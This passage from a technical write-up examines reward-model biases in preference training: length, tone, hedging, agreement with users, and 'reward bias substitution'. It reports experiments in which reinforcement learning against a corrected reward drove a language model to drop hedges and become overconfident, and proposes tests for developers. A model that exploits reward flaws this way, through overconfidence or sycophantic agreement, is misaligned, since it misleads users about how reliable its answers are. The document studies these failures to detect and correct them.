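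Tone is the hardest feature to separate from content. Arena has a language model sort responses into five levels from very negative to very positive. Its definition of neutral includes "factual" and "objective", while negative includes "mildly critical", so a response that corrects a user's false belief could count as negative because of its content. Emojis, exclamation marks and stock compliments measure tone more narrowly, but a program can count them without judging the content. If a broader tone score is necessary, it should first be tested on rewritten responses. The score should change when the same content is worded more warmly or coolly, and stay about the same when only the correctness changes.

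The weights will still leave out some features. Lamparth and colleagues describe an automated audit of a Skywork reward model that compared its scores on rewritten responses with a strong language model's judgements. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that the judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A program could count the spaces, but few developers would think to do so. An invented quotation is a matter of content, which surface weights should not adjust for.

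### Persistent biases in recent reward models

Correcting for length has not removed the other biases. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models were also sensitive to the order of the answer options, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

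The paper found two biases that were harder to remove. One was agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, which ranged from 24% to 63% across the five models. The other was a correlation between the scores and how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models, which averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

Subtracting a single direction from a reward model's internal activations reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer position. The same kind of correction could not reduce harmful agreement with users without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other losses. Surface weights would probably have the same problem, because a single agreement score does not measure whether the user is right. Using the source model as a surface feature is also risky, because some language models write better answers.

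Hedging is a more promising feature to include in the surface model, because a developer can count common hedging phrases. But hedging is appropriate when the answer is uncertain, so the goal is to stop the reward model from penalizing it without regard to accuracy. None of these tests compares a reward model before and after a length correction, so they show only that there are other biases to exploit.

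### When a correction moves the bias

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one misleading feature increased its reliance on others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of methods for reducing such reliance, adds that most evaluations check only the misleading features that researchers already know about.

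Lamparth and colleagues call the equivalent problem in preference training reward bias substitution, in which a correction reduces one bias and optimisation then exploits a correlated feature instead. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps of reinforcement learning against a fixed Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

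| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on those questions | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

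Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their values before training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline. The proposed explanation is that hedges add words and the reward model already scores them lower, so the penalty makes the language model even more likely to drop them.

Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of them. The accuracy estimate at the strongest penalty is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward increasingly depended on confidence, and they used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can cause harm that a multiple-choice test misses, but weaker evidence about how it does so.

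Length may also be tied to sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

#### How far this carries over to weighting

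The experiment applied a penalty to the reward instead of retraining the reward model on weighted pairs. But length weights can have the same effect as a fixed penalty per word, and reinforcement learning depends only on the scores, however the developer obtained them. Weighting therefore also carries the risk that another surface feature will replace length.

The effect may not be the same size with a fitted propensity. The researchers set the penalty by hand, and if the scores were log-odds, 8 points would mean odds of about 3,000 to 1. The example surface model from earlier sections gives only 0.4 points per 100 words. Score scales differ between reward models, so this comparison is rough, but a fitted propensity would probably make a much milder correction.

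Weighting also has a risk that a fixed penalty lacks, because it changes which pairs a reward model of limited capacity learns from. If short winning responses tend to sound confident, giving them more weight could make the reward model score confident responses higher. But a developer can add hedging to a joint surface model and correct for both length and hedging in the same training run.

#### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the move

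The proof that fixed test scores cannot reveal an over-correction also covers a bias that has moved. Lamparth and colleagues use a reward equal to length plus confidence plus quality, and a correction that deletes the length term. They then let a language model optimise the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. Deleting the length term changes the optimised responses by

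change in average confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

change in average quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

The covariances describe the starting language model's responses. If its longer responses hedge more, the first covariance is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its longer responses are better, the correction lowers quality. Four starting models with different covariances can therefore lead to a clean success, a success with a side effect, a harmful substitution and an over-correction. All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical, even if the test includes perfect quality labels.

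The argument depends on the test responses being distributed differently from the language model's own. If the test responses come from the starting model, a developer can reweight them to predict the effect of optimisation, but the prediction is unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the starting model rarely produces. The proof covers corrections applied to an existing reward. For DPO methods that change the data or the loss, the researchers expect the same conclusion but do not prove it.

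They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, including length balancing and patterning. None reported enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own re-evaluation. Another 12 reported better final responses but did not adequately track other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on the quality of optimised responses. The published results are compatible with several outcomes and do not show that the methods failed.

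One of the re-evaluations used post-hoc calibration, which subtracts an estimated length effect from the scores. Across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, which best-of-n sampling compares, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Propensity weights avoid part of this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. But a single length coefficient can still average over opposite patterns in different types of prompt.

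### Testing a weighted reward model

A useful test compares the weighted reward model with an unweighted one trained on the same pairs with the same settings. Before training, the developer should write down which features the weights use and which others to track. A sensible minimum is length, formatting, hedging, stated confidence and agreement with the user.

1. **Score held-out conflicting pairs for every feature on the list.** This includes features left out of the weights. Pairs in which two features disagree are especially informative. In the formatting example, the more formatted response leads by 0.43 points when it is longer and 1.57 when it is shorter, which exposes the length penalty that the averages hide. About 400 pairs of each kind give a standard error of at most 2.5 points on accuracy.

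2. **Change one feature at a time.** Rewriting a response to make it longer, more formatted or more hedged, while keeping its content, tests whether the score responds to form. Some pairs should have verified answers, so that the developer can check whether a change in style makes a wrong answer beat a right one.

3. **Optimise against both reward models.** Best-of-64 sampling is a cheap start, followed by a short reinforcement learning run if the budget allows. The developer should use at least two starting language models from different families, because the covariances that determine the outcome belong to the language model.

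4. **Measure the responses that come out.** For each tracked feature, compare the average under the weighted and unweighted reward models. Judge quality with something independent of the reward, such as verified answers or expert raters, and include open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones.

Developers also need to check the spread of the scores. In the formatting example, length weights reduce the typical score gap (its root mean square) from 1 to 0.80. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, so scaling all the scores equally does not affect it. But in reinforcement learning, smaller gaps have the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without this check, a developer could mistake weaker optimisation for less bias.

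If quality improves and no other tracked feature changes, the correction has worked, as far as these measurements show. If quality stays the same or falls while another feature changes, substitution is likely. If quality falls and no other tracked feature changes, that suggests over-correction or a change in an untracked feature.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with the weights flattened by raising them to powers below 1. If quality beats the unweighted model's at any of these powers, the full correction was too strong. If it never does, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developer should drop it from the surface model or control for quality.
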